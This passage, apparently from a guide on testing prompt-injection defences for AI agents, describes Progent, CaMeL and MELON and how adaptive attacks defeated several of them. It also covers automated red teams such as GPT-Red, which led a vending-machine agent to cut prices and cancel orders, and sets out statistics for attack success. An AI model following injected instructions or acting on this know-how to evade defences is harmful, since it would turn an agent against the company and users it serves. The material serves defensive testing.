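*Progent* applies rules to individual tool requests. A rule might allow the payment tool only if the destination account is on the company's list of approved suppliers. An injected instruction could still cause the model to request a payment to a criminal's account, but the software would refuse it. Progent can be added to an existing agent without rebuilding it. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The check is fixed software, but a language model can write the rules and loosen them as the agent works, so attackers can target that model.

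*CaMeL* requires a rebuilt agent. It keeps untrusted content out of the plan, so an email can't add a step to it. A special program carries out the plan and tags each piece of data with its source and who may see it. The program checks these tags before using a tool. An account number from an email would be tagged as untrusted, and a rule could stop the agent from sending money to it, however the email was worded. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It processed almost three times as much text.

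These guarantees apply only to what the rules cover. Invoice payments are hard to protect because they have to depend on some untrusted content. The company can take the account number from its own list, but the amount has to come from the invoice. A rule about accounts therefore stops a stranger from redirecting a payment but doesn't stop a dishonest supplier from inflating one. The system could ask a person to confirm each amount, but people who get too many requests start to approve them without looking.

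Restricting an agent's actions also does nothing when the harm comes from the text it writes. The policy summariser has no dangerous tools, yet hidden instructions could make it misstate the limit on expenses. A rule based on tags fails if the tags are wrong, for instance if the software treats everything the clerk types as trusted and the clerk pastes in a supplier's message. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels that leaked information indirectly through the way the program behaved.

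### Testing a defence whose rules the attacker knows

Developers have mostly measured these defences with AgentDojo's standard attacks, which predate the defences. Narisetty and colleagues argued in June 2026 that this could make the defences look stronger than they are, and proposed a protocol for testing them against attackers who know the rules.

Under the protocol, testers optimise the wording of an injection against the particular defence, forge the origin of data, trick people into approving an action, and look for side channels. They record how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval, and how much extra computing the defence needs. Measuring useful work prevents a defence from scoring perfectly by blocking everything.

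The researchers' actual trial was much smaller. They tested only Progent, on an agent built with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. In three of AgentDojo's four settings, they paired each of the first eight user tasks with every malicious task. Their adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that presented the malicious action as a harmless, already authorised step, in the hope that the model writing Progent's rules would permit it. The table gives the share of task pairs in which the attacker's goal was reached, averaged over three runs.

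| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly reduced the success of the standard attack. The adaptive result is harder to interpret because the better-informed attacker did worse on average. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion. The researchers suggest that the polite disguise made the instruction less persuasive to the agent itself. A sensible attacker would use the better attack in each setting, for an average success rate of about 4.8%.

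The undefended agent also resisted in the workspace, so the zeros there aren't evidence that a defence worked. In one trial that the researchers examined in detail, the malicious instruction reached the model, which ignored it and answered the user's question about appointments. They think small models tend to resist while reading and summarising, and are easier to divert when the user has already asked for an action such as sending money. If so, a payment agent needs its own tests even when a summariser built on the same model has done well.

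The defence also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended runs made about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A company might accept this for an agent that handles a few large payments, but not for one that handles thousands of routine ones.

Progent's developers had found similarly low rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, when they ran their own adaptive attacks with a stronger model, GPT-4o. Both sets of results favour Progent, but neither is conclusive. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds this kind of defence, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. Three runs on the same tasks show that the result is repeatable, but not that it applies to other tasks.

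Most of the protocol remains untried. The researchers in this trial did not optimise attacks automatically with access to the model's internals, forge the origin of data, target human approvers or search for side channels. They did not test CaMeL or a strong current model. They also left out what may be the most important attack, in which the attacker reaches the goal using only actions the rules allow. The payment company can test this itself by giving its red team the rules and asking how much money they could take without breaking any.

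### What calls for a retest

Testers can often find the gap in their evidence about an agent by listing the sources it reads and the actions it can take. Suppose the payment agent reads the inbox and the supplier list, and can draft a payment, reply to an email or save a note. An injection in either source could lead to any of the three actions, which makes six routes. Adding a fourth action creates two more routes, and then adding a third source creates another four. Testers can start with these new routes.

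| Change | What to test | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Every source combined with the new action, and sequences in which the new action prepares an old one | Tests of old actions that the new tool can't affect |
| New content source | Injections placed in that source, aimed at every harmful action | Tests of the software's rules, if they apply to all sources alike |
| Wider permissions | The newly permitted actions, with testers who know the new limits | The rate at which the model requests harmful actions, if its instructions and the attackers' likely effort are unchanged |
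| New model | All injection tests that depend on the model's behaviour, with new attacks as well as old ones | Direct tests of the software's rules and of who can write to each source |

**New tools** can undermine old protections. If the company gives the agent a tool for updating the supplier list, an injected instruction could make the agent add the attacker's account to the list and then request a payment to it. The rule allowing payments only to approved accounts would still be enforced but would no longer protect the company. Tools from outside suppliers need a separate check, since Li and colleagues warn that a misleading tool description can steer an agent's choices and that some add-ons run with all of the agent's privileges.

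**New content sources** are easy to overlook when an agent reaches them through a familiar one. An agent that starts opening links in emails is also reading the web, and one that accepts reports from another company's agent is exposed to whatever that agent has read. If outsiders can write to the new source, the company should treat it the same way as the inbox.

**Wider permissions** can increase the damage from injections even if the model and the attack success rate stay the same. If the company raises the limit for automatic payments from £500 to £5,000, each successful injection can steal ten times as much. Attackers may also put in more effort because a success is worth more.

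**A new model** requires the most work, since it can respond differently to every source. Even if the company's old attacks fail, attacks written for the new model may succeed. CAISI measured its 11% attack success rate before anyone had written an attack for the model it was testing.

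## Attackers who adapt and tests that must be renewed

Test results can become misleading because someone studies a system and writes attacks for it, as CAISI's red team did, but they can also go out of date without this. Suppose most criminals who target payment agents hide their instructions in attachments this year and in calendar invitations next year. A company that tests only for instructions hidden in attachments will then be preparing for attacks it rarely receives.

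Testers need separate methods to measure how attackers adapt to a particular system and how attackers' methods shift in general. An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimised against the system and defence under test, so testers have to produce new ones for each version. To measure the general shift, testers need dated records of attacks, so that they can check how well a defence built on earlier attacks copes with later ones. A good result on one test is little evidence of a good result on the other. A filter might catch nearly all of next year's mass-produced emails but fail against one criminal who has tried 200 versions of an email on a copy of the filter. A *static test set*, a fixed collection of attacks that testers reuse, measures neither change.

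### How an adaptive attack proceeds

Most adaptive attacks on language models follow a loop that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, divide into four steps. Suppose the payment company's red team wants the agent to pay a test account:

1. **Propose.** The team writes several candidate emails.
2. **Score.** It sends each one to a copy of the system and records how close the agent came to paying. An email that made the agent open the payment tool scores higher than one the agent ignored.
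3. **Select.** It keeps the most promising candidates, and perhaps a few unusual ones so that the search doesn't narrow too early.
4. **Update.** It uses what it has learned to write the next batch, and returns to step 2 until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

People can run this loop by hand, and software can run it in several ways. In a search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another scores the results. In reinforcement learning, training changes the attacking model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write the kind of text that scored well. Gradient attacks work well on images but are still unreliable on text, because one word can't be changed gradually into another.

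The loop depends on a good score. If the score recorded only success or failure, the search would be little better than guessing until the first success. But a more detailed score can reward the wrong thing. In one of the trials by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, although this revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

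Attackers can adapt by learning how a defence works, trying repeatedly, or both. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms for the two because researchers call either one "adaptive". Attacks on a defence called MELON show the difference. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time asking only for a summary of what the agent's tools returned. If the agent requests the same action both times, MELON treats the content as containing an instruction. Nasr and colleagues first ran their search without any information about MELON, and it succeeded on 76% of tasks with one model. When they gave it a full description, it found instructions that the agent followed in the first run but not the second, and succeeded on 95%.

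### The same mistake with image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* circumvented seven defences that worked mainly by disrupting the gradient that attack software follows. Some added a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others made the calculation so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. The adversarial examples still existed, but the usual software could no longer find them.

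When a defence included a step with no usable gradient, the researchers ran the real defence but used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate which way to change the image. With this and similar methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The other two defences in the study used adversarial training.

The paper also lists signs that a low success rate comes from a weak attack rather than a strong defence. If testers allow much larger changes and the success rate doesn't rise, something is wrong with the attack. With no limit on changes, the attack should succeed every time, because the attacker can replace the whole image. Another sign is that random changes find errors the gradient attack missed. These checks take little effort, and testers should run them before they accept a low success rate.

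Two years later, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. One common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one, which made it a static attack.

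Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the 13 failures can't be used as a failure rate for published defences in general. But they did report every defence they had initially selected. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle of defences being proposed and broken, and concludes that none yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle both text and images.

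### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, found that researchers were repeating the mistake with language models. Many tested their defences on fixed lists of known jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran general attack software without adapting it. The team chose 12 defences of four types. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model to resist attacks, some filter the model's inputs or outputs, and some rely on a secret check such as MELON's second run.

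The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The filter PIGuard did better than the others but failed on 71% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they don't rank the defences reliably.

MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks. The adaptive search raised this to 96%. The table compares it with three other models, none of which had an added defence. Each percentage in the table is the share of 80 AgentDojo tasks in which the attacker achieved their goal. The search could use up to 800 queries per task. MetaSecAlign's static rate is 5% in the table because the researchers used one standard attack and a selection of tasks.

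| Model | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

MetaSecAlign's training raised the median number of queries needed to find a successful attack from 14 to 37, but it barely reduced the share of tasks on which the search eventually succeeded. The static test made this modest gain look like near immunity. With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack failed every time, both with no defence and with each of seven defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded 47% to 81% of the time across those eight set-ups, so the static results could not have helped a company choose between them.

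The researchers left out defences such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted content, because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen tasks. A company can therefore learn little from the results about software that restricts an agent's actions.

#### People and automated search

The team also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the automated search attempted 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of these, while for each one, at least one participant succeeded.

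This comparison favours the people, because it sets one run of the search against up to several hundred independent attackers. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The search might also have done better if the researchers had restarted it several times. A company can reasonably conclude that automated search can match a capable individual, but that a varied group will find attacks the search misses.

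### Is the assumed attacker too strong?

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much it costs to break. The owner of a payment agent, however, needs to know the cost. A defence that takes a week of expensive computing to break may be adequate if each successful attack steals £490 and the method soon stops working.

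Their results suggest that computing power wasn't the main obstacle, though. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries allowed. A criminal could send that many emails, although writing them took a strong language model and a lot of processing.

The more generous assumption is that an attacker gets as much feedback as the search, which could use the agent's responses and, against filters, the filter's confidence score. A stranger who emails the payment agent may learn only whether money arrives. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, give their automated attacker the user's task and a transcript after each attempt, a threat model they call deliberately permissive. They point out that a real attacker rarely knows the set-up and risks being caught with every failed attempt.

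But an attacker can get feedback by rehearsing on a similar agent, and once one person has found an attack, others can reuse the text without repeating the search. The company therefore shouldn't dismiss an attack just because it took 500 queries to develop.

The company can deal with this objection by running the same search with several limits on the number of attempts. Suppose attacks succeed on 2% of tasks within ten attempts, 15% within 100 and 60% within 800. The ten-attempt result is the most relevant for an outsider who can get only a few documents into the policy library and never sees a summary. Testers should run that search without feedback from the summaries too. The 800-attempt result is closer for a criminal who has a copy of the payment agent. Approval then can't depend on the model's resistance, and the company needs evidence that the payment limits and the clerk's checks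 still work after an attacker has misled the model.

### Testing on the future

Even when no attacker is studying a particular system, a test can overstate how well a defence works if the training and test data aren't separated by time. Suppose a gang sends the company 40 nearly identical emails in May. If testers divide the company's records at random, perhaps 30 of the emails go into the filter's training data and ten into the test. The filter recognises those ten by their wording and scores well, but the score doesn't show how it will handle emails from a different gang in June.

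In *time-ordered testing*, testers train a defence on records from before a certain date and test it only on later ones. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, used this approach to re-examine software that detects malicious Android apps. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and measured performance with the F₁ score:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

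When researchers trained and tested two Android malware detectors on a mix of apps from 2014 to 2016, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83, where 1 is a perfect score. When they trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Some of this fall may reflect ordinary changes in Android software rather than new tricks by attackers, but either would leave the detectors' users less protected.

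Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training item must be older than every test item.
- The malicious and harmless items in each test period must date from the same period. Otherwise, a detector can score well by learning to distinguish old software from new.
- The share of malicious items in the test must match the share in real use.

Breaking the third condition can hide serious weaknesses. One version of MaMaDroid, trained on 2014 data in which 90% of the apps were malicious, scored 0.96 on later data with the same share of malicious apps. When that share was a realistic 10% in the test data, it scored 0.30.

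They also proposed a single measure of performance over time, called area under time. If f₁ to f_N are the scores in N successive months, it averages each neighbouring pair and then averages the results:

AUT = (1 ÷ (N − 1)) × Σ (f_k + f_{k+1}) ÷ 2, for k = 1 to N − 1

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7, the same as three scores of 0.7, even though the first detector is getting worse. An owner should therefore look at the monthly scores as well. In the Android trials, a deep-learning detector had a better two-year AUT than DREBIN, 0.64 against 0.58, but DREBIN did better for the first few months, so the choice between them depends partly on how often the owner can retrain.

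A more recent study, *AsmRAG* (2026), found a much slower decline. It tested three malware detectors on samples first seen between June 2023 and December 2024, divided into four periods. From the first period to the last, the F₁ score of one detector, EMBER, fell from 0.948 to 0.905, and that of the paper's own detector fell from 0.968 to 0.951. The difference between the studies shows that a retest interval borrowed from another system could be far too long or needlessly short. It doesn't show that detectors in general now last longer, because the studies used different data. Retraining may not solve the problem, since the extended version of the Android study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that retrained detectors could still perform inconsistently over time.

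#### Dates for prompt injections

The payment company can apply the same method to its injection filter by tuning it on attacks first seen up to June and testing it on those first seen from July to December. This requires a reliable date for each attack, which many public collections don't include. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't reveal change over time, however it is divided.

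If the attacks are undated, testers can hold out a whole source of them, for example by tuning the filter on four public collections and testing it on a fifth. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which detectors' AUC was several percentage points higher with ordinary random splits than on a held-out collection. Testing on a held-out source shows how well a filter handles unfamiliar attacks, but not how quickly its performance is declining.

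The supplier of a language model may have trained it on attacks from after the company's chosen date. Suppose the company tests a filter on attacks from September, but the filter uses a model trained on web pages up to October. The model may have already seen those attacks. The company should ask for the model's training cut-off and give most weight to attacks that appeared after that date.

### GPT-Red and automated renewal

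Writing adaptive attacks by hand for every new model is slow, and Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that such attacks could not be automated. Developers now automate much of this work with language models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an automated red team that looked for weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that the company could fix them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) introduced a stronger version, which the company uses only internally.

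OpenAI trained GPT-Red by *self-play*, in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models learn at the same time. In each simulated scenario, GPT-Red controls a specific element, such as part of a web page or the body of an email. It is rewarded when it makes a defender fail, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

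All the published results come from OpenAI's own tests. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in an internal copy of the public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people did better than automated attackers. The new result is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each side had and how skilled the people were, but it is at least a reason not to assume that people will always find more.

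A trial on a vending machine in OpenAI's office is more informative about real attacks. GPT-Red developed attacks on a simulation of the AI agent that ran the machine, then used them against the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. Although one machine is a small sample, the trial supports the assumption that a criminal could rehearse on a copy of the payment agent and then succeed against the original.

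OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol's very low failure rate against direct attacks was measured in scenarios kept out of training, but with GPT-Red, the attacker it had trained against. Attackers did far better against the same model on the Gray Swan benchmark, although differences in the number of attempts and the type of attack may explain part of the gap. It makes sense for a developer to use one red team to train a model and a different one to decide whether the model is ready.

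### Why more attacks can teach a model less

Thousands of successful attacks from one tool may all be the same attack. In November 2026, He and colleagues examined how this repetition affects defences. They ran two automated red teams, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model called Qwen3-4B in 560 simulated tasks. PISmith collected 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282. They then trained a copy of the model on each collection to resist prompt injection, and tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark with three attack methods not used in training.

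For each copy, they reported the result of the most successful method. After reinforcement learning, attackers reached their goal in 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection of attacks, compared with 27.5% against the copy trained on the smaller one.

He and colleagues think the likely cause is that the red teams repeated a few strategies in different words. To check, they had a language model describe how each attack worked and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They then measured how well this list explained attacks from another source. For both red teams, the score soon stopped improving, even as the number of attacks grew.

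The test is too small to settle the matter. The rates come from only 40 tasks, with 19 successful attacks on one copy and 11 on the other. When the researchers instead trained the models by copying correct responses, the order reversed, with five successful attacks on the copy trained on the larger collection and six on the other. A second model showed differences of only one or two tasks. In the main comparison, the more vulnerable copy also completed more ordinary tasks, 60.8% compared with 54.6%, so some of the other copy's resistance may have come from being less willing to act.

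The researchers' own red team, which earns extra rewards for new strategies, collected even more attacks from Qwen3-4B (8,299) and produced the most resistant copy under both training methods. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself. The results fit the view that variety matters more than quantity, though this red team also sampled tasks differently from the others.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which developers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training, but most of the attacks followed two templates. After this training, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis also report that GPT-Red settled on a narrow group of strategies when OpenAI trained it against a single defender, which helps to explain why OpenAI uses a varied group of defenders.

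#### Counting techniques

Repeating the same few techniques distorts tests as well as training, because testers may miss the most effective one. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to fake the structure of a conversation. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

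They therefore recommend reporting *technique coverage* next to the attack success rate. Coverage is the share of the 34 techniques on their list, grouped into six classes, that produced at least one successful attack. A higher success rate can come with lower coverage. In another study they cite, a search that kept refining what worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct weaknesses, while one that kept trying new ideas succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81.

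For revalidation, testers should record every technique they tried, including those that failed. Finding that only two of 34 techniques worked is encouraging if testers tried all 34 properly, but not if they tried only three.

### What belongs in the test collection

No single group of attacks can reveal old weaknesses, recent trends and weaknesses specific to one system all at once, so a company that relies on a payment agent needs four groups.

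| Group | What it is for | Where the attacks come from | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | Finding out whether an update has brought back a weakness that developers had fixed | Attacks that beat an earlier version | Developers and testers |
| Recent attacks | Checking the system against methods now in use | Incidents, threat reports, new research and competitions | Testers first, then developers |
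| Hidden tests | Checking whether a defence works beyond the examples its developers know | Testers who work separately from the developers | Only those testers |
| Fresh adaptive attacks | Looking for weaknesses in the present version | A red team that knows the system and its defences | The red team, until it reports |

The company should report results for old and recent attacks separately. Suppose it runs 900 old attacks, which all fail, and 100 recent ones, of which 20 succeed. The combined success rate is 2%, but the rate for recent attacks is 20%.

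#### Adding attacks

Testers should add an attack to the collection only after they have made it work on something, such as an earlier version of the agent or one with its defences switched off. Otherwise, if the attack fails in a later test, the reason may be only that they copied it badly. For attacks from real incidents, they should also replace personal details and use a dummy account.

Each entry needs the date the attack was first seen, its source, technique and goal, where it enters the system, and which versions it has beaten. Testers should store a description of the method along with the text, so that when the supplier replaces the model, they can write a new version of the attack instead of only repeating wording that suited the old model.

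One campaign can fill the collection with near-duplicates. If the company receives 60 versions of the same fraudulent email, testers might keep three that differ in useful ways, because running all 60 would add little information. They might also record the total separately, since it indicates how common the attack is.

#### Retiring attacks

An old attack that keeps failing is still worth running, because it would show if an update undid the repair. Testers should remove it from the regular tests only if it duplicates another entry, if they find that they scored it wrongly, or if its route into the system no longer exists. For instance, they can remove attacks hidden in spreadsheets if the agent stops opening spreadsheets. They should archive these attacks rather than delete them, since the company may restore the feature.

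If running all the old attacks becomes too expensive, testers can run a different sample after each minor update and the full set after a new model is introduced or on a fixed date. Each sample should include every technique and every harmful outcome, because a purely random one could leave out a rare attack that empties the company's account.

Recent attacks should move to the old group after a set time in the collection, perhaps six months. Successful adaptive attacks should move to the old group as soon as developers have tried to fix the weakness. The red team then has to try new attacks on the repaired version, because a fix may block one wording without stopping the technique.

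#### Keeping tests hidden

Hidden tests lose their value if developers train on them, even by accident. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) describes a simple way to check whether a prompt-injection detector was trained on test data. The audit searched one detector's training data for the first 80 characters of every attack in a public test set, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. This catches copied text but not paraphrases. Only two of the detectors in the study had enough published information about their training for the audit, so a company that buys a detector should assume that the developers have seen every public test.

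Developers can also learn about a hidden test from its results. Suppose they build 20 versions of a filter that all let through 10% of attacks in the long run. They run each version on the same 100 hidden attacks and choose the one with the best score. If the scores vary independently, the winner will let through about 5% of them by luck. The testers should therefore limit the number of runs and check the chosen version on attacks that played no part in choosing it.

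When a hidden attack succeeds, developers need to know enough to fix the weakness. Testers can first tell them the harmful outcome and the general technique. If that isn't enough, testers should release the attack, move it to the old group and write a replacement that uses a different approach. Developers could pass a merely reworded version by recognising the same trick.

Testing a hosted model can also leak the hidden attacks, because the company has to send them to the supplier's computers, where the supplier may store them and use them for training. The company can ask for a contract that forbids this, run the test on a copy it controls if one is available, or treat the attacks as exposed after the first run.

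### How often to renew each group

Results from new adaptive attacks need an expiry date even when the system stays the same, because red teams acquire better methods and software. A red team might succeed today with an attack that last year's team could not carry out.

The company can decide how often to add recent attacks by comparing the success rates of new and old entries. Suppose it adds attacks every three months, and those from the latest quarter succeed 9% of the time while those from the previous year succeed 2% of the time. Attackers are then adapting faster than the defence, and monthly additions would make sense. If the rates stay close for several quarters and the new attacks include unfamiliar techniques, the company could add attacks less often. A small gap is weak evidence that the defence is keeping up if testers have only collected new wordings of old attacks.

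The company can also watch for unfamiliar material in ordinary use. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) studies how to detect when a stream of prompts begins to include jailbreaks from a source new to the detector. The method works without data on whether any of the jailbreaks succeeded. An alarm could prompt testers to collect examples early, but the detector may miss one carefully written email among thousands.

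The company should also test more often where an attack could do more harm, so it might renew the policy summariser's tests twice a year and the payment agent's every month. If it can afford only a few days of skilled red-team work, it should spend them on the payment agent and rely on automated attacks for the summariser. It should not postpone that work because researchers have published few new attacks lately, since a criminal who has found a way into the company's system has no reason to publish it.

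## Measuring the results and deciding whether approval stands

After testing the payment agent, the red team might report that 2% of its attempts succeeded. The company needs more than that figure to decide whether the agent may keep paying invoices.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two suppliers offer competing versions of the agent, and 10 of 500 attack attempts succeed against each.

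| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, per attempt | 2% | 2% |
| What the attacker achieved | A false statement in a reply | A payment of £490 |
| Skilled work per success | 20 hours | 30 minutes |
| Result of repeating a successful attack | Works 1 time in 20 | Works 9 times in 10 |
| Genuine invoices wrongly blocked | 6% | 1% |

The company could reasonably approve A, perhaps with a clerk checking its replies, and reject B. An attempt on B earns the attacker £9.80 on average (2% of £490), so the attack is worth trying if each attempt costs £2 in time and new email accounts. Raising that cost to £12 would remove the profit without changing the success rate, but only until the attacker found an attack that worked, because repeating it would bring in about £441 an attempt.

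A is worse than B at letting genuine invoices through. If the company receives 10,000 genuine invoices a month, A wrongly holds up 600 and B only 100. Testers therefore need to run genuine work through the system alongside the attacks.

Multiplying the rate of each harmful outcome by its cost gives an average loss per attempt. This average is useful for small losses that the company can recover from, but it is a poor guide to disasters. A one in 10,000 chance of losing £1 million gives an average loss of £100, which understates the risk to a company that couldn't survive losing £1 million.

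### What 300 failed attempts can establish

If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the measured rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance of 300 failures in a row is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. An attacker who can make k attempts succeeds at least once with probability

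1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. So even if 300 attempts in testing all fail, an attacker could still be likely to succeed within 100. To show with the same confidence that the risk over 100 attempts is at most 5%, testers would need about 5,800 attempts without a success.

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Testers can easily break the second assumption. Suppose their 300 attempts consist of 30 emails sent ten times each, and the model nearly always treats the same email the same way. They have effectively made about 30 attempts, and the upper bound is nearly 10%.

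As a quick check, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to repeated attempts by the number of attempts. The ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 in the paper's main experiments. A much lower ratio suggests that testers are rerunning one attempt. A high ratio doesn't prove that the attempts are independent, since a model can refuse the same request in 300 different wordings.

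The formula also covers only one measure of an attack's success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes attacks that succeed at least once in k attempts from attacks that succeed every time. If an attack works 90% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is over 99.99%, but the chance of five successes is 59%. A stranger with many email addresses needs only one success, while a dishonest supplier who would lose the contract after one suspicious invoice needs an attack that works reliably.

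### Why average rates mislead over many attempts

In CAISI's trials with five malicious tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be below one in a billion, and the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. The chance of success must therefore have varied by task, and CAISI did find that attacks succeeded far more often on some tasks than on others. In a hypothetical case, four tasks with a 71% chance and one that never succeeds would average 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25.

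Putting an average rate into the formula therefore overstates how many tasks an attacker will eventually beat and hides the tasks on which they are almost certain to succeed. The payment company should do the calculation separately for each harmful outcome.

Calculating a separate rate for each task can produce the opposite error. If all 100 attempts at a task fail, its measured rate is zero, and the formula predicts that no attempt will ever succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error for jailbreaks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They made repeated attempts at 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two models and two automated graders. When they used the first 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed, the task-by-task calculation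 was wrong by 12.04 percentage points on average.

Their own method had an average error of 1.66 points. It assumes that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share of requests beaten within n attempts, the method predicts the share beaten within a larger number, N, as

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α

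The testers estimate α from the spread of results across requests. The higher α is, the faster extra attempts beat the remaining requests. If 60% of requests are beaten within 100 attempts and α = 0.3, the formula predicts that about 80% will be beaten within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues also found that a test with one attempt per request can rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing the letters of a request worked less well than a trained attack model on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.62% of requests and the attack model on 75.16%, according to one of the graders.

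Extrapolation from small tests is still open to dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that attack success does not follow a clean power law, a type of formula used for such extrapolation, and that an apparent change in the pattern at high numbers of attempts may come from the datasets' limited size. A company can use such a forecast to decide how many more attempts to pay for, but it shouldn't treat it as an upper limit on risk.

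### An attacker who learns

None of these calculations bounds the risk from an attacker who learns from failures or invents a new method. If the attacker improves with practice, p rises from one attempt to the next. If the attacker invents a method, the existing results include no trials of it, so they can't be used to estimate its success rate.

Repeating the same tests doesn't show how a system will handle new attacks. If CAISI had run the strongest older attack a hundred times as often, it would have estimated that attack's 11% success rate more precisely, but it would not have learned that a new attack could succeed 81% of the time. Longer runs of the original tests would probably also have missed the weaknesses that Nasr and colleagues found in 12 defences. A confidence interval covers only random variation within one set of methods, so a report should name those methods next to the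 interval.

### Attempts and hours before the first success

A test that records when each success came is more useful than one that records only the total. *Depth, Not Breadth* uses the expected number of queries before an attacker first succeeds. If M attempts at a task include s successes, and the order is random, the first success comes on average at attempt

(M + 1) ÷ (s + 1)

Four successes in 99 attempts give an average of 20 attempts to the first success. The paper reports the median across tasks that attackers beat at least once. Testers should also report the share of tasks that attackers never beat. Without it, a system that lost on only one task out of 50, at the third attempt, would look as weak as one that lost on all 50 at the third attempt.

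Feng and colleagues asked how many attempts per request an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of requests. The answers were 223, 320 and 484 for the three combinations they reported. A script can easily make that many attempts on a system with no query limit, but a person sending invoices to a watchful clerk would struggle to.

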